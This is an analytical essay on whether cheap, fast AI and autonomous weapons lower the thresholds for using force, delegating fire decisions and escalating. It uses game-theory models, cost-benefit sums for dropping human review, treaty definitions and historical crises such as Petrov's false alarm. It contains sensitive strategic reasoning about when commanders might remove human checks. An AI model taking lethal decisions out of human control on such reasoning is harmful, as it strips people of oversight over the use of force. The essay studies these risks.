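# Do cheap, fast AI systems make it easier to take security decisions without a human?

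## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer aircraft, sort surveillance images and propose targets, and some weapons now select their own targets. Researchers, diplomats and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how this affects decisions about using force. Many of them hold that cheap machines that act within seconds make governments more willing to attack, or to take other serious security action, without a person deliberately deciding on the particular act.

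Two imagined flights over the same disputed border illustrate the concern. An air force sends a reconnaissance aircraft with a crew of two. A senior officer signs the order, planners arrange a rescue in case the aircraft goes down, and if the other side shoots it down, the government has to explain the death or capture of its crew. A few kilometres away, a platoon launches a one-way attack drone, which has no crew and destroys itself on the target. Such drones can cost as little as $400, according to an opinion article on the war in Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a security news site. If the drone carries software that recognises armoured vehicles, it can find and attack one after the platoon has lost radio contact, without any person choosing that vehicle.

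Much writing on the subject treats the difference between those flights as one change with one effect. For example, the essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes some autonomous weapons as having "a much lower threshold for first use or accidental escalation". That phrase groups a government's decision to use weapons first with an accident that no government wanted.

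### Three claims that can come apart

The threshold for using force is how much must be at stake before a decision-maker orders a military or comparable coercive action. If cheap, fast AI systems lower this threshold, leaders order strikes over disputes they would once have left to diplomats.

The threshold for delegation is how much people must expect to gain before they let a machine act without a person approving each action. If the threshold falls, commanders switch a system to automatic for a smaller saving in time or staff.

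Escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity or scope, whether by intention or by accident. The claim is that an incident escalates more easily when cheap, fast AI systems are involved. The extreme case is a "flash war", a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.

Delegating the decision to fire, using force more readily and escalating a conflict are three different things. Suppose a country protects its air bases with guns that shoot down incoming drones automatically. It has delegated the decision to fire, but its leaders may be no readier to start a fight, since the guns can't hit anything beyond the bases. They also have less reason to retaliate after an attack that does no damage. Now suppose its neighbour flies remote-controlled drones on raids that it would never have sent pilots on, with an officer approving every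 shot. The neighbour uses force more readily without delegating the decision. If one of those drones is shot down, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg expects "remote-controlled restraint", meaning that losing an uncrewed aircraft provokes milder retaliation than losing a crewed one. If he is right, there will be more raids but less escalation from each.

Conflicts can also become more frequent without doing more total harm. A commenter on the forum essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* warned that a lower threshold for conflict does not necessarily mean more conflict once each conflict is weighted by its severity. Ten raids that kill one person each do less harm than a single battle that kills fifty. The commenter also doubted that the threshold falls much, arguing that leaders go to war over national interest and that history does not show them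 becoming much more willing to fight as their weapons become more precise. That argument has some force, but it concerns precision, which spares people near the target. A government that no longer risks its own pilots has a different and more selfish reason to use force more readily.

### Cost and speed

"Cost" can mean money, the attacker's own casualties, staff time or political consequences, and a system can reduce one of these without reducing the others. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, the political scientists Sterbenz and Trager describe war with autonomous weapons as drastically cheaper and as carrying little risk to human life, presumably meaning lives on the user's side. They also call the weapons cheap to deploy "both financially and politically".

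Weapons that are cheap individually can still be expensive in total. A $400 drone makes a single attack cheap, but The Cipher Brief also reports that Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of drones, which would pay for seven million at $400 each.

*Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations, points out that autonomous weapons shield commanders and operators completely from physical danger. It adds that armies have always sought this distance and have a duty to protect their own people. Remote-controlled drones already provide most of this protection, so the fall in casualties has little to do with AI. Autonomy mainly reduces the number of staff needed. Each remote-controlled drone ties up a pilot, so the supply of pilots limits how many can fly, and software that finds its own targets loosens that limit. The political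 effect is harder to determine. Voters may care less about a raid in which none of their soldiers can die, but a drone that hits a school or crosses the wrong border can do its owner serious political harm.

Speed also has three parts: detection (noticing that something is there), decision (working out what it is and what to do about it), and action (doing it). AI can shorten any one of these without changing the others, and the consequences differ. Software that spots a missile launch sooner gives a leader extra minutes to think, while software that aims and fires sooner leaves the leader on the other side with fewer. According to The Cipher Brief, cheap drones and automated target recognition have cut the time between seeing a target and shooting at it from days to minutes.

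Cost affects whether an action looks worth taking, and speed affects who has time to take part in the decision. A cheap weapon leaves time for a cabinet meeting if it works slowly, but one that works in seconds may leave no time for anyone to take part, even if it is expensive.

### The person and the loop

Military writers call the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting a "loop", and they describe human control by the person's position relative to it. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or supervising the particular action. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch set out these positions in a 2012 report, and most later writers on the subject have kept them.

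In practice, these forms of human control overlap. An officer can approve one shot, every vehicle in a column, or anything that moves inside a marked area for the next hour. In the last case, the officer has given approval but has not chosen any particular target. A supervisor with half a second to press the stop button has no veto, unlike one with ten seconds, but an organisation chart would put both "on the loop". The same is true of a supervisor who watches forty machines and one who watches a single machine.

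The Cipher Brief describes how human approval can become a formality even while the rules still require it. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets and decide which are worth a munition. At that rate, a new target appears about every fifty seconds, day and night, and ten reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week, would have under three minutes for each. People under that sort of load are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so a person who is formally in the loop may in effect have little influence on the decision.

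Avengers is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The same article contrasts Avengers with Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone that detects and destroys Russian drones in mid-air without a person approving each interception. A decision-support system does not necessarily give people more control than an autonomous weapon does. An exhausted analyst who clicks "yes" four hundred times in a shift may have less control than a commander who switches on Octopus for twenty minutes over an empty field.

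### What states call an autonomous weapon

Governments have never agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapon. The United States, in its directive on autonomy in weapons, includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. France has reserved the term for machines that can change their own rules of operation, which excludes nearly everything now in service. Some other definitions are broad enough to include land mines.

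The gap has narrowed lately. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms which cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in 2016 they gave the work to a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2025 the group's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention. Whether to add "identify" was among the most debated questions in one week of talks that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December the group's *Rolling text* (2025) listed all three functions. Adding "identify" narrows the definition, because a weapon whose operators identify the target for it might then fall outside it.

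The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Shortly before the adoption, in a session that the United Nations transcribed automatically, he explained how to read the key paragraph, which he called a "working characterization". The paragraph characterizes systems by what they can do. The group had declined proposals to characterize them by the purpose of their design or their primary function. He also said that the characterization covers a system that receives only a category of targets and works out for itself which objects within it to attack. He distinguished this from a case where the attacking personnel have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation, which implies that a weapon sent against that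 formation may fall outside the characterization.

How far the text can be relied on is open to dispute. Türkiye's delegation put on record at the same session that it regards the characterization as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called an earlier draft of the paragraph "workable and principled" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained in Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that delegates had substantially diluted the text in the final hours. The text is non-binding, so states now share a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon but still have no binding definition. In November the member states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument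 but, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, left open whether it will be binding.

### The decisions at issue, and the machines that already took some of them

Weapons are only part of the subject. Four kinds of decision come up again and again in the argument over cheap, fast machines:

- **Strikes:** whether to attack a person, vehicle or building, and which one.
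- **Air defence:** whether to fire at an approaching aircraft, drone or missile, which may turn out to be friendly or civilian.
- **Cyber responses:** whether to cut off an intruder, and whether to go further and break into the machines from which the attack seems to come.
- **Nuclear warning:** whether to treat an alarm about incoming missiles as real, with minutes left to decide. Software can do harm here without firing anything, if people believe a false alarm.

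Since the 1970s, warships have carried radar-guided air-defence guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can fire without a person approving each shot. The crew sets the criteria and switches the gun to automatic, and it then searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires. A missile flying just above the waves may come over the horizon only a minute or two before it hits, and the gun can reach it only in the final seconds, which leaves too little time to ask for permission. Tanks carry smaller systems that work the same way, such as Israel's Trophy and Russia's Arena. Naval mines, which explode when a ship triggers them and need no one watching, are older than any of these systems.

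None of this needed modern AI, and shipboard guns of this kind are not cheap, at millions of dollars each. Navies accepted automatic fire because nothing slower would work, so these guns are a fairly clean example of speed making delegation easier to accept without low cost. The nature of the targets also made automatic fire easier to accept. In the ICRC's analysis, objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, are much less likely to be civilian at the moment of impact than a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and has since returned to its ordinary route. A ship's gun also fires only at what comes towards the ship.

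Any claim about AI has to start from that baseline. One more automatic gun that shoots at missiles is little evidence that people delegate more readily than they did in 1980. A machine that picks its targets from the trucks on a road, or that breaks into a foreign server without a human ordering it to, would be stronger evidence.

### What the evidence could show

Formal models can show that a claim is internally consistent and which assumptions it needs, but not how large an effect is. Historical crises involve real leaders with lives at stake, but the machines were cruder than today's AI systems, and the best-known cases became famous because something went wrong or nearly did.

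Wargames and surveys can change a single detail, such as whether an aircraft has a crew, and hold the rest constant, which is impossible with historical cases. But no lives are at stake, and the participants are seldom the people who would make the real decisions. Experiments on people who review a machine's advice measure how often they catch its errors. The results help show whether human approval is a meaningful check, but they provide little evidence about whether states go to war.

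Some researchers have also had language models play the leaders in a simulated crisis. Language models are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, give advice and, with software tools, take actions. The results describe what the models do when they are given the decision, but don't show whether people would let them make it.

Current wars show actual practice, but secrecy and sales claims obscure the evidence. Both sides were already fighting, so these wars provide little evidence about what it takes to start a war. Cyber incidents are better logged, but a break-in is very different from a bombing. Government rules record what officials have promised.

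The claim about force would be in doubt if states that acquired cheap uncrewed weapons used force no more often than similar states without them, or if wargame players with drones attacked no more often than players with pilots. A rising number of drone strikes would not be enough to show whether the claim is true, since some of those strikes replace raids that pilots would have flown anyway.

It would be strong evidence against the claim about delegation if commanders with fast, cheap autonomous systems kept approving each attack even when the delay lost them targets and soldiers. The claim would also be weaker if they let the systems decide only where no human could react in time, as ships' crews did fifty years ago.

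If the claim is right about escalation, incidents with uncrewed or automated systems should end in more violence than comparable incidents with crews. If they don't, the claim is wrong about individual incidents. Total violence could still rise if cheaper systems lead to more incidents, and a study that counts only what happens after each shootdown can miss this increase.

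## The theory: how low cost and high speed could change the decision

### Cheaper war and the room for a settlement

If going to war carries less political risk for a government, more war seems likely. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about autonomous weapons. When machines replace soldiers, fewer of the attacking country's own people die, so its leaders risk less politically. The paper predicts less protest at home against wars on much weaker countries, and more low-intensity fighting between countries of similar strength, which could then spread. It argues that the danger grows as the weapons improve, even if fewer civilians die.

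Their argument is about the attacker, but the country under threat can offer a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two governments ever fight when war destroys things that both would rather keep. They could have agreed beforehand to whatever result the war produced and avoided the losses.

In his model, two countries, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, measured on the same scale as the territory. A can therefore expect p − cA from a war and prefers any settlement that gives it more. B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + cB. The settlements that both prefer to war lie between those two limits, and Fearon calls them the bargaining range.

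Suppose country A would win a war over territory with probability 0.6. If each side's losses from fighting are worth 0.2 of the territory, both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 of it. If the losses fall to 0.05 each, the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.65, but giving A 0.6 still leaves each country 0.05 better off than fighting would. In this model, lower losses therefore don't cause war by themselves, provided that neither government is risk-seeking.

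Fearon traces wars between rational governments mainly to two problems. Governments hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get a better deal, and they can't always trust each other to keep a bargain. The first problem is more dangerous when war costs less, because a smaller misjudgement is then enough to rule out a deal. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.70, while B puts A's chance at only 0.55. If war would cost each side 0.2, A wants at least 0.50 and B will concede up to 0.75, so a range of settlements would satisfy both. If war would cost each side 0.05, A wants at least 0.65 and B will concede no more than 0.60, so no settlement satisfies both, although their estimates haven't changed. A deal is possible only while the gap between their estimates, here 0.15, is smaller than their combined costs, which are 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

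The two costs need not fall together. A drone removes the risk to the attacker's pilot but not to the people below. If only A's cost drops to 0.05 and B's stays at 0.2, the range runs from 0.55 to 0.80. Suppose A holds half the territory. It used to prefer that to a war worth 0.40, but the war is now worth 0.55, so A can credibly threaten to attack. If B understands this, it will hand over a little land to avoid a war, and the only visible result of A's lower threshold for using force will be a concession made under threat.

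A is usually unsure of B's resolve, though, and may then gamble. Fearon considers a case in which A seizes some territory and leaves B to accept the loss or fight. He shows that if A's own costs are not too large, its best move generally carries some risk of war. In an invented example, A would again win with probability 0.6, and B's cost of war is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. A can take 0.7 of the territory, which B will accept in either case, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its cost is high. If war costs A 0.2, taking 0.9 is worth 0.65 on average, so A does better with the safe 0.7. If war costs A only 0.05, taking 0.9 is worth 0.725, so A does better to take it despite an even chance of war. Only A's own cost differs between the two cases, which makes this the best theoretical support for the claim that cheap machines lower the threshold for using force.

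AI could also change how badly governments misjudge each other. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which reduces uncertainty should help deterrence, and that writers on escalation often overlook this. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may easily disagree about who is ahead. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, fears that leaders will put too much trust in software that forecasts victory. Such software can compare equipment and budgets, but it has little information about morale or luck.

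Secrecy is probably the harder obstacle. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew far more than Russia's about how good the Japanese army had become. They couldn't just announce it, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them. A government with excellent targeting software is in much the same position, and analysing its own data faster doesn't help it convince other governments of how good the software is.

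Opponents can also find other ways to harm an attacker that sends machines instead of soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves expect countries that can no longer kill an invader's soldiers to turn to terrorism and assassination. An attacker who foresees this will not expect its losses to be low. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly chance. Lower expected losses may make war more likely without letting anyone predict which dispute will turn violent.

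### When a human check is worth keeping

The threshold for delegation depends on a different comparison. A person who reviews a machine's proposals catches some of its mistakes but also takes time. Review is worth keeping when

**error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error > review time × (staff cost + cost of delay per minute)**

with staff cost also counted per minute. The left side is the harm that an average review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

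In another invented example, a machine proposes the wrong target in 5% of cases, a reviewer catches half of those mistakes, and each mistake does 1,000 units of harm. The average review therefore prevents 25 units of harm. Suppose a review takes two minutes. If each minute of staff time and delay is a loss of 5 units, the total loss is 10 units and the commander should keep the review. If each minute is a loss of 20 units, the total is 40, and a commander who goes by this sum will let the machine act alone, even though it is no more accurate than before.

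Speed affects the decision to keep a human reviewer by changing how much a delay matters. A two-minute review hardly matters when the target is a bunker, but it may mean losing a ship when a missile is one minute away. The danger of waiting depends partly on the opponent. If its drones strike within seconds of appearing, waiting becomes more dangerous for every defender, including those who would much rather keep their reviewers. A force's own speed can also make delay matter more. An army that needs a day to organise a strike can attack only things that stay put. Once it can strike within five minutes, it can also attack moving trucks, and some of them will get away during a two-minute review.

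Low cost matters mainly because it increases the number of cases. A force that sends out ten times as many drones has ten times as many cases to review, though the harm each review prevents and the loss it causes stay the same. Delays grow because the force doesn't hire ten times as many reviewers. Ten people who take two minutes per case can review 300 cases an hour. If 600 arrive in an hour, the last one has to wait another hour. Even at 4 units a minute, that wait causes a loss of 240 units, nearly ten times what the review is worth.

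Suppose the reviewers instead spend one minute on each case and so catch only a quarter of the mistakes. Each review then prevents 12.5 units of harm, which justifies the review at 5 units a minute but not at 20. A force has the strongest reason to do without reviewers when its systems are both cheap and fast. If they are only cheap, it can accept hurried reviews, and if they are only fast, it can hire more reviewers.

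Low cost can also reduce the harm per error as the commander counts it, because wasting a $400 drone on a decoy is a small loss. Killing a family in the wrong car does no less harm than before, but a commander who ignores that harm will drop human review far too early.

However, dropping the review isn't always a mistake. If better software cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, a review prevents only 5 units of harm, which doesn't justify a two-minute delay, even when the delay matters less. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that tired, angry or badly trained people also make deadly errors, so a human check doesn't always help. People may also die if an attacking drone gets through while an officer is still checking what it is, and their government may then feel bound to retaliate.

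Reviewers also block some correct actions. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observes that a warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. On the same budget, reducing one kind of mistake generally increases the other. Suppose the reviewer in the example wrongly blocks 2% of the correct proposals, losing 500 units each time. This reduces the value of the review by 9.5 units, to 15.5. At 5 units a minute, the review is still worth keeping, but its value now exceeds its cost by 5.5 units instead of 15.

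Commanders have to make this comparison without knowing the true error rate. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, until experience corrects both errors. Commanders would therefore drop review too early at first, and later keep it where it does more harm than good. They may also overestimate how many mistakes their reviewers catch. If automation bias leads a reviewer to approve nearly everything, the review adds delay and catches almost no errors. A commander who sees this can train the reviewers, give them more time or, most cheaply, remove them.

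### A few dangerous incidents or many mild ones

The expected number of escalations is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. If Lin-Greenberg is right about remote-controlled restraint, uncrewed flights lower the chance but may raise the number. These invented figures show how the result can go either way:

| Flights over the border | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations | Chance of at least one |
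|---|---|---|---|
| 10 crewed | 10% | 1 | 65% |
| 50 drones | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 150 drones | 1% | 1.5 | 78% |

Each drone flight is a tenth as risky as a crewed one, so 100 drone flights carry the same total risk as ten crewed flights. Fifty drone flights are safer than the ten crewed ones, and 150 are more dangerous. Whether drones reduce the total risk therefore depends on how many more flights a government orders when no crew is at risk.

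The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that each flight carries the same risk, regardless of what happened on the others. In practice, the country being flown over may get used to the drones, or it may tolerate forty flights and lose patience at the forty-first. The table also does not account for differences in severity.

A government that considers one flight at a time can miss the total risk. Renic discusses a principle that discourages small uses of force, such as a single missile strike or a special forces raid, when they are likely to escalate into open war. A leader who applies it to each of the 150 flights separately finds a 1% risk every time and approves them all, even though together they carry a 78% chance of escalation, which the same leader might never accept in a single decision.

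Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a longer multiplication of the same kind to examine how small wars could lead to a war between great powers. They multiply the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that nobody defuses it. Modest changes compound, so if all four factors rise by a fifth, the result roughly doubles.

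They judge that AI may well raise the last three factors, although deniable proxies and better tools for managing crises could limit the effect. They assess only the direction of each change, not its size. No Cold War proxy war ended in a great-power war, which they credit partly to direct communication and to the hours leaders had for each decision. If they are right, low cost raises the risk early on by making small clashes more frequent, and speed raises it later by leaving less time to defuse them.

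### Striking first out of fear

Two governments can each prefer peace and still attack, because each fears the other is about to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether rational leaders could do this. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

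In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each side, and war is worth 0 if both attack. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. If h is 0.5, both sides prefer peace to a successful surprise attack. Schelling then adds a probability P that the other side attacks when it shouldn't, because its leaders are irrational or someone launches by mistake. Waiting is then worth 1 − P − Ph, and striking first is worth h(1 − P), so waiting is better only if P is less than 1 − h.

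With h at 0.5, that limit is also 0.5. If the chance of a mistaken attack is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and striking first 0.4, so both sides wait. If the chance is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking first 0.2, so both attack. Schelling found that each side's worry about the other's worry makes no difference until the risk of a mistaken attack passes the limit, and then war is certain. He had wondered whether fear would build up gradually.

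Faster weapons can bring both sides closer to that limit. If they let an attacker destroy most of the enemy's forces before the enemy can respond, h rises. If h reaches 0.9, the limit falls to 0.1, and a 0.2 chance of a mistaken attack becomes enough to make both sides strike. Letting machines fire without human approval may also raise P, if they make mistakes that a person would have caught.

But speed can also help the defender. In a footnote, Schelling allows for surprise attacks that fail and multiplies h by the chance Q that surprise succeeds, which makes the limit 1 − Qh. If better warning cuts Q from 1 to 0.5 and h stays at 0.9, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.55. Software that detects an attack sooner therefore makes both sides less inclined to attack first. Schelling concludes that a country may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, because an enemy that can't be surprised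 has less reason to shoot first.

Having many expendable forces also weakens the pressure to strike first. Schelling gives an example in which each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the defender needs 100 survivors to retaliate. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker has to fire just over 200 missiles if the defender starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. Cheap drones spread over hundreds of sites could protect a country in the same way, and no crew dies when some are lost. A captain with sixty sailors on board has good reason to shoot before being sure of an attack, whereas an uncrewed patrol boat can hold its fire and take the first hit.

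But the attacker's weapons get cheaper too. Firing 2,400 missiles at 800 targets would once have bankrupted the attacker, but 2,400 drones at $400 each cost less than a million dollars. Whether cheap forces calm a crisis therefore depends on whether they are better at surviving an attack or at launching one.

### Machines reacting to machines

In Schelling's model people still decide to attack, however frightened they are, but nobody makes that decision in a flash war. The name echoes the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped to drive American share prices down and back up within minutes.

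Suppose two navies send armed, uncrewed boats to patrol the same strait, and both have programmed their boats to return fire. One boat shoots down a drone that has come too close. The other side's boats treat this as an attack and shoot back, and the first side's software calls in missiles. Each system follows its programming. By the time an admiral hears about the drone, both sides have lost ships and have a real reason to keep fighting.

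Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side replies. After twenty replies, the violence is about 38 times its starting level if each reply is 20% stronger than the last, and about 1% of that level if each is 20% weaker. Speed doesn't change either result, but it determines whether anyone can step in. The two presidents have almost three weeks to telephone each other if replies come once a day, but only twenty seconds if they come once a second.

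A flash war needs more than fast machines. Both sides must have let their systems fire without human approval at targets other than incoming weapons, their responses must escalate, and the fighting must continue without waiting for supplies. Boats run out of ammunition and reinforcements take hours to arrive, which gives people time to intervene even if the first minute was automatic. Attacks on computer networks have fewer such pauses.

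CSIS objects that accounts of flash wars rest on scenarios and illustrative games and that no one has tested them. In 2023 it ran two exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. In the first round of the crisis, they responded in much the same way whether or not they knew how capable the rival's AI was. That is some evidence against the idea that AI in itself makes people jumpy, though with so few players a moderate effect could easily go undetected. The exercises provide little evidence about flash wars, because human players chose from a list of options and no automated systems fired at each other.

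CSIS also argues that a system trained on past crises would treat war as improbable, because wars are rare. This may be true of software that advises a president on what a rival intends. The argument doesn't apply to a gun on a patrol boat, which follows a rule about approaching objects and doesn't estimate whether a war is starting.

Some governments might want an automatic response. Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on an unlucky number. The box's owner can't switch it off and tells the enemy that it will stop only when the enemy gives in. Nobody would believe a leader who threatened to start such a war deliberately, but the box creates a real danger of war without anyone having to decide to start one. Schelling adds that the more automatic the device is, the less reason the enemy has to hold out and test its owner's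 resolve.

The threat works only because the enemy has time to give in between spins. Machines that exchange fire every second create the risk but leave no one time to back down. Automation can make a threat more credible, but only if the enemy knows about it in advance and can still comply.

### Surviving a first strike and having time to think

Nuclear weapons raise both the risk of skipping human review and the risk of waiting for it. A mistaken launch would do so much harm that even a tiny error rate justifies a careful check. But a government that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders within minutes also has an enormous amount to lose by waiting.

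Horowitz argues that whether a country automates its nuclear decisions depends mainly on how confident it is in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces in a first attack has more reason to automate than one that is sure its submarines will survive. The latter can wait, and it gains little from handing decisions to software it doesn't fully trust. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted to automate than countries with safer forces, though he doesn't claim that either has done so.

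Fast conventional war can add to the pressure. Leaders may fear losing too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning (firing before the enemy's missiles land) or pre-delegation (authorising lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons). Neither policy requires AI, and under pre-delegation a person still makes the decision, but both policies leave less time to discover that an alarm was false.

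If AI enables drones and sensors to track mobile missile launchers and submarines, governments could become less confident that their weapons would survive an attack, and so less able to wait before firing. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will be easy. An attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they moved. Tracking submarines would take vast numbers of quiet sensors with better batteries than today's. Rendall and colleagues cite a more recent essay in which Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligent AI's attempts at such a strike. They reply that false fears can still make leaders quick to shoot in a crisis. This is a fair point, because Horowitz's own argument depends on how safe a government believes its weapons to be.

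Even frightened governments have reasons to show restraint. Horowitz notes that armed forces want weapons that work and that leaders want to keep control over nuclear use, so both should distrust software whose behaviour they can't fully test. Some automation might also make a vulnerable country feel safer. Uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stay out for months are harder to destroy than ones that return to base every few weeks, but they carry a greater risk of accidents because no one is on board to stop a mistake.

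Faster detection could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes twenty minutes to arrive and analysts need eight minutes to confirm the launch. If software can confirm it in two, the leader has eighteen minutes to decide instead of twelve. Horowitz thinks extra time like this could encourage deliberate thinking and make a hasty response to a false alarm less likely.

However, the software has to be right, and its designers have to train it largely on simulated attacks because there are so few real ones. The leader also has to use the six minutes to think, and an enemy can eliminate that extra time with faster missiles. Horowitz finds reasonable arguments on both sides and says there isn't yet the evidence to decide between them, because states have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear forces.

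## Historical crises, accidents and market crashes as comparisons

The public record contains little about modern AI in crises between states, so people who argue about its effects turn to older cases. Six come up repeatedly. In the slowest, governments had five weeks to avoid a war, and in the fastest, an exchange halted trading for five seconds. In each case, a plan, a warning system or a program pushed people towards an action, though none involved AI in today's sense.

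### Weeks and hours: 1914 and 1962

The mobilization plans of 1914 worked a little like computer programs. Each plan fixed which trains would carry which troops to which border, and staff officers had spent years fitting the timetables together. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its army planned to defeat France within about six weeks, before Russia's slower army could be ready, so it had to invade Belgium within days of mobilizing.

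A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later. Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilization of the Russian army on 29 July, withdrew it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and approved it again the next day. Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilizing, and declared war on 1 August when it did not. The same day, Wilhelm heard from London that France might stay neutral, and he wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The news from London was a misunderstanding, and the army went west.

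The mobilization plans of 1914 made waiting look dangerous, because each general staff feared being a few days late. Many writers go further and conclude that the timetables took the decision out of people's hands, which overstates the case. The head of the German army's railway section later argued in a book that his trains could have gone east, so the plan may have been less rigid than Moltke claimed. Historians still disagree about how far the plans caused the war and how far governments wanted it or accepted the risk. Mobilization was slow enough to leave time for telegrams and even for the tsar to change his mind, and calling up millions of reservists was hugely expensive, but neither the slow pace nor the expense prevented the war.

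The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended better, though it included a shootdown that Moscow had not approved. On 27 October, Soviet radar crews in Cuba accurately tracked an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for more than an hour. Two Soviet generals could not reach their commander. They feared that the pilot had photographed their missile positions and knew that he would soon be out of range, so they ordered their men to fire. The pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, died.

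President Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to respond to such a shootdown by destroying the missile site responsible. A machine with that instruction would have carried it out. Kennedy had hours to think and decided to wait, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw his nuclear missiles from Cuba.

Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that more autonomy would make a crisis like this one more brittle. A commander can tell people to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means. But the Soviet generals had orders of roughly that kind, and they fired. The case is good evidence for giving heads of government time, but much weaker evidence for relying on the discretion of officers who have only minutes to decide.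 Money had nothing to do with either decision. Anderson's death added to the pressure on Kennedy to retaliate, so the drone shootdowns of 2015 and 2019 are a better guide to what happens when no pilot dies.

### Minutes: Petrov and the Vincennes

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on watch in a bunker near Moscow one night in September 1983 when the satellite warning system showed one American missile on its way, and then four more. In Scharre's retelling, Petrov knew the system was new and didn't trust it. He also couldn't see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He called the crews of the ground radars, who saw nothing coming over the horizon. He later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even, but he told his superiors the system was malfunctioning.

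Scharre argues that an automated system would have followed its programming, with no check on whether the new sensor was reliable or the attack plausible. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that developers can train today's language models to be cautious, and that these models can reason about why someone might launch five missiles. Part of what Petrov did would be easy to automate without a language model. A rule that satellites and radars must agree before anyone treats a warning as real would have caught this false alarm. His doubt that a real attack would involve only five missiles is harder to automate, because somebody would have to foresee it or rely on a model to produce it under conditions that nobody can test.

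Human judgement and the few minutes Petrov had to telephone the radar crews both helped, while cost played no part. But Petrov put the odds at even, and on another night he might have reported the false alarm as a real attack. He also had no authority to launch anything. Soviet leaders would still have had to decide, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war.

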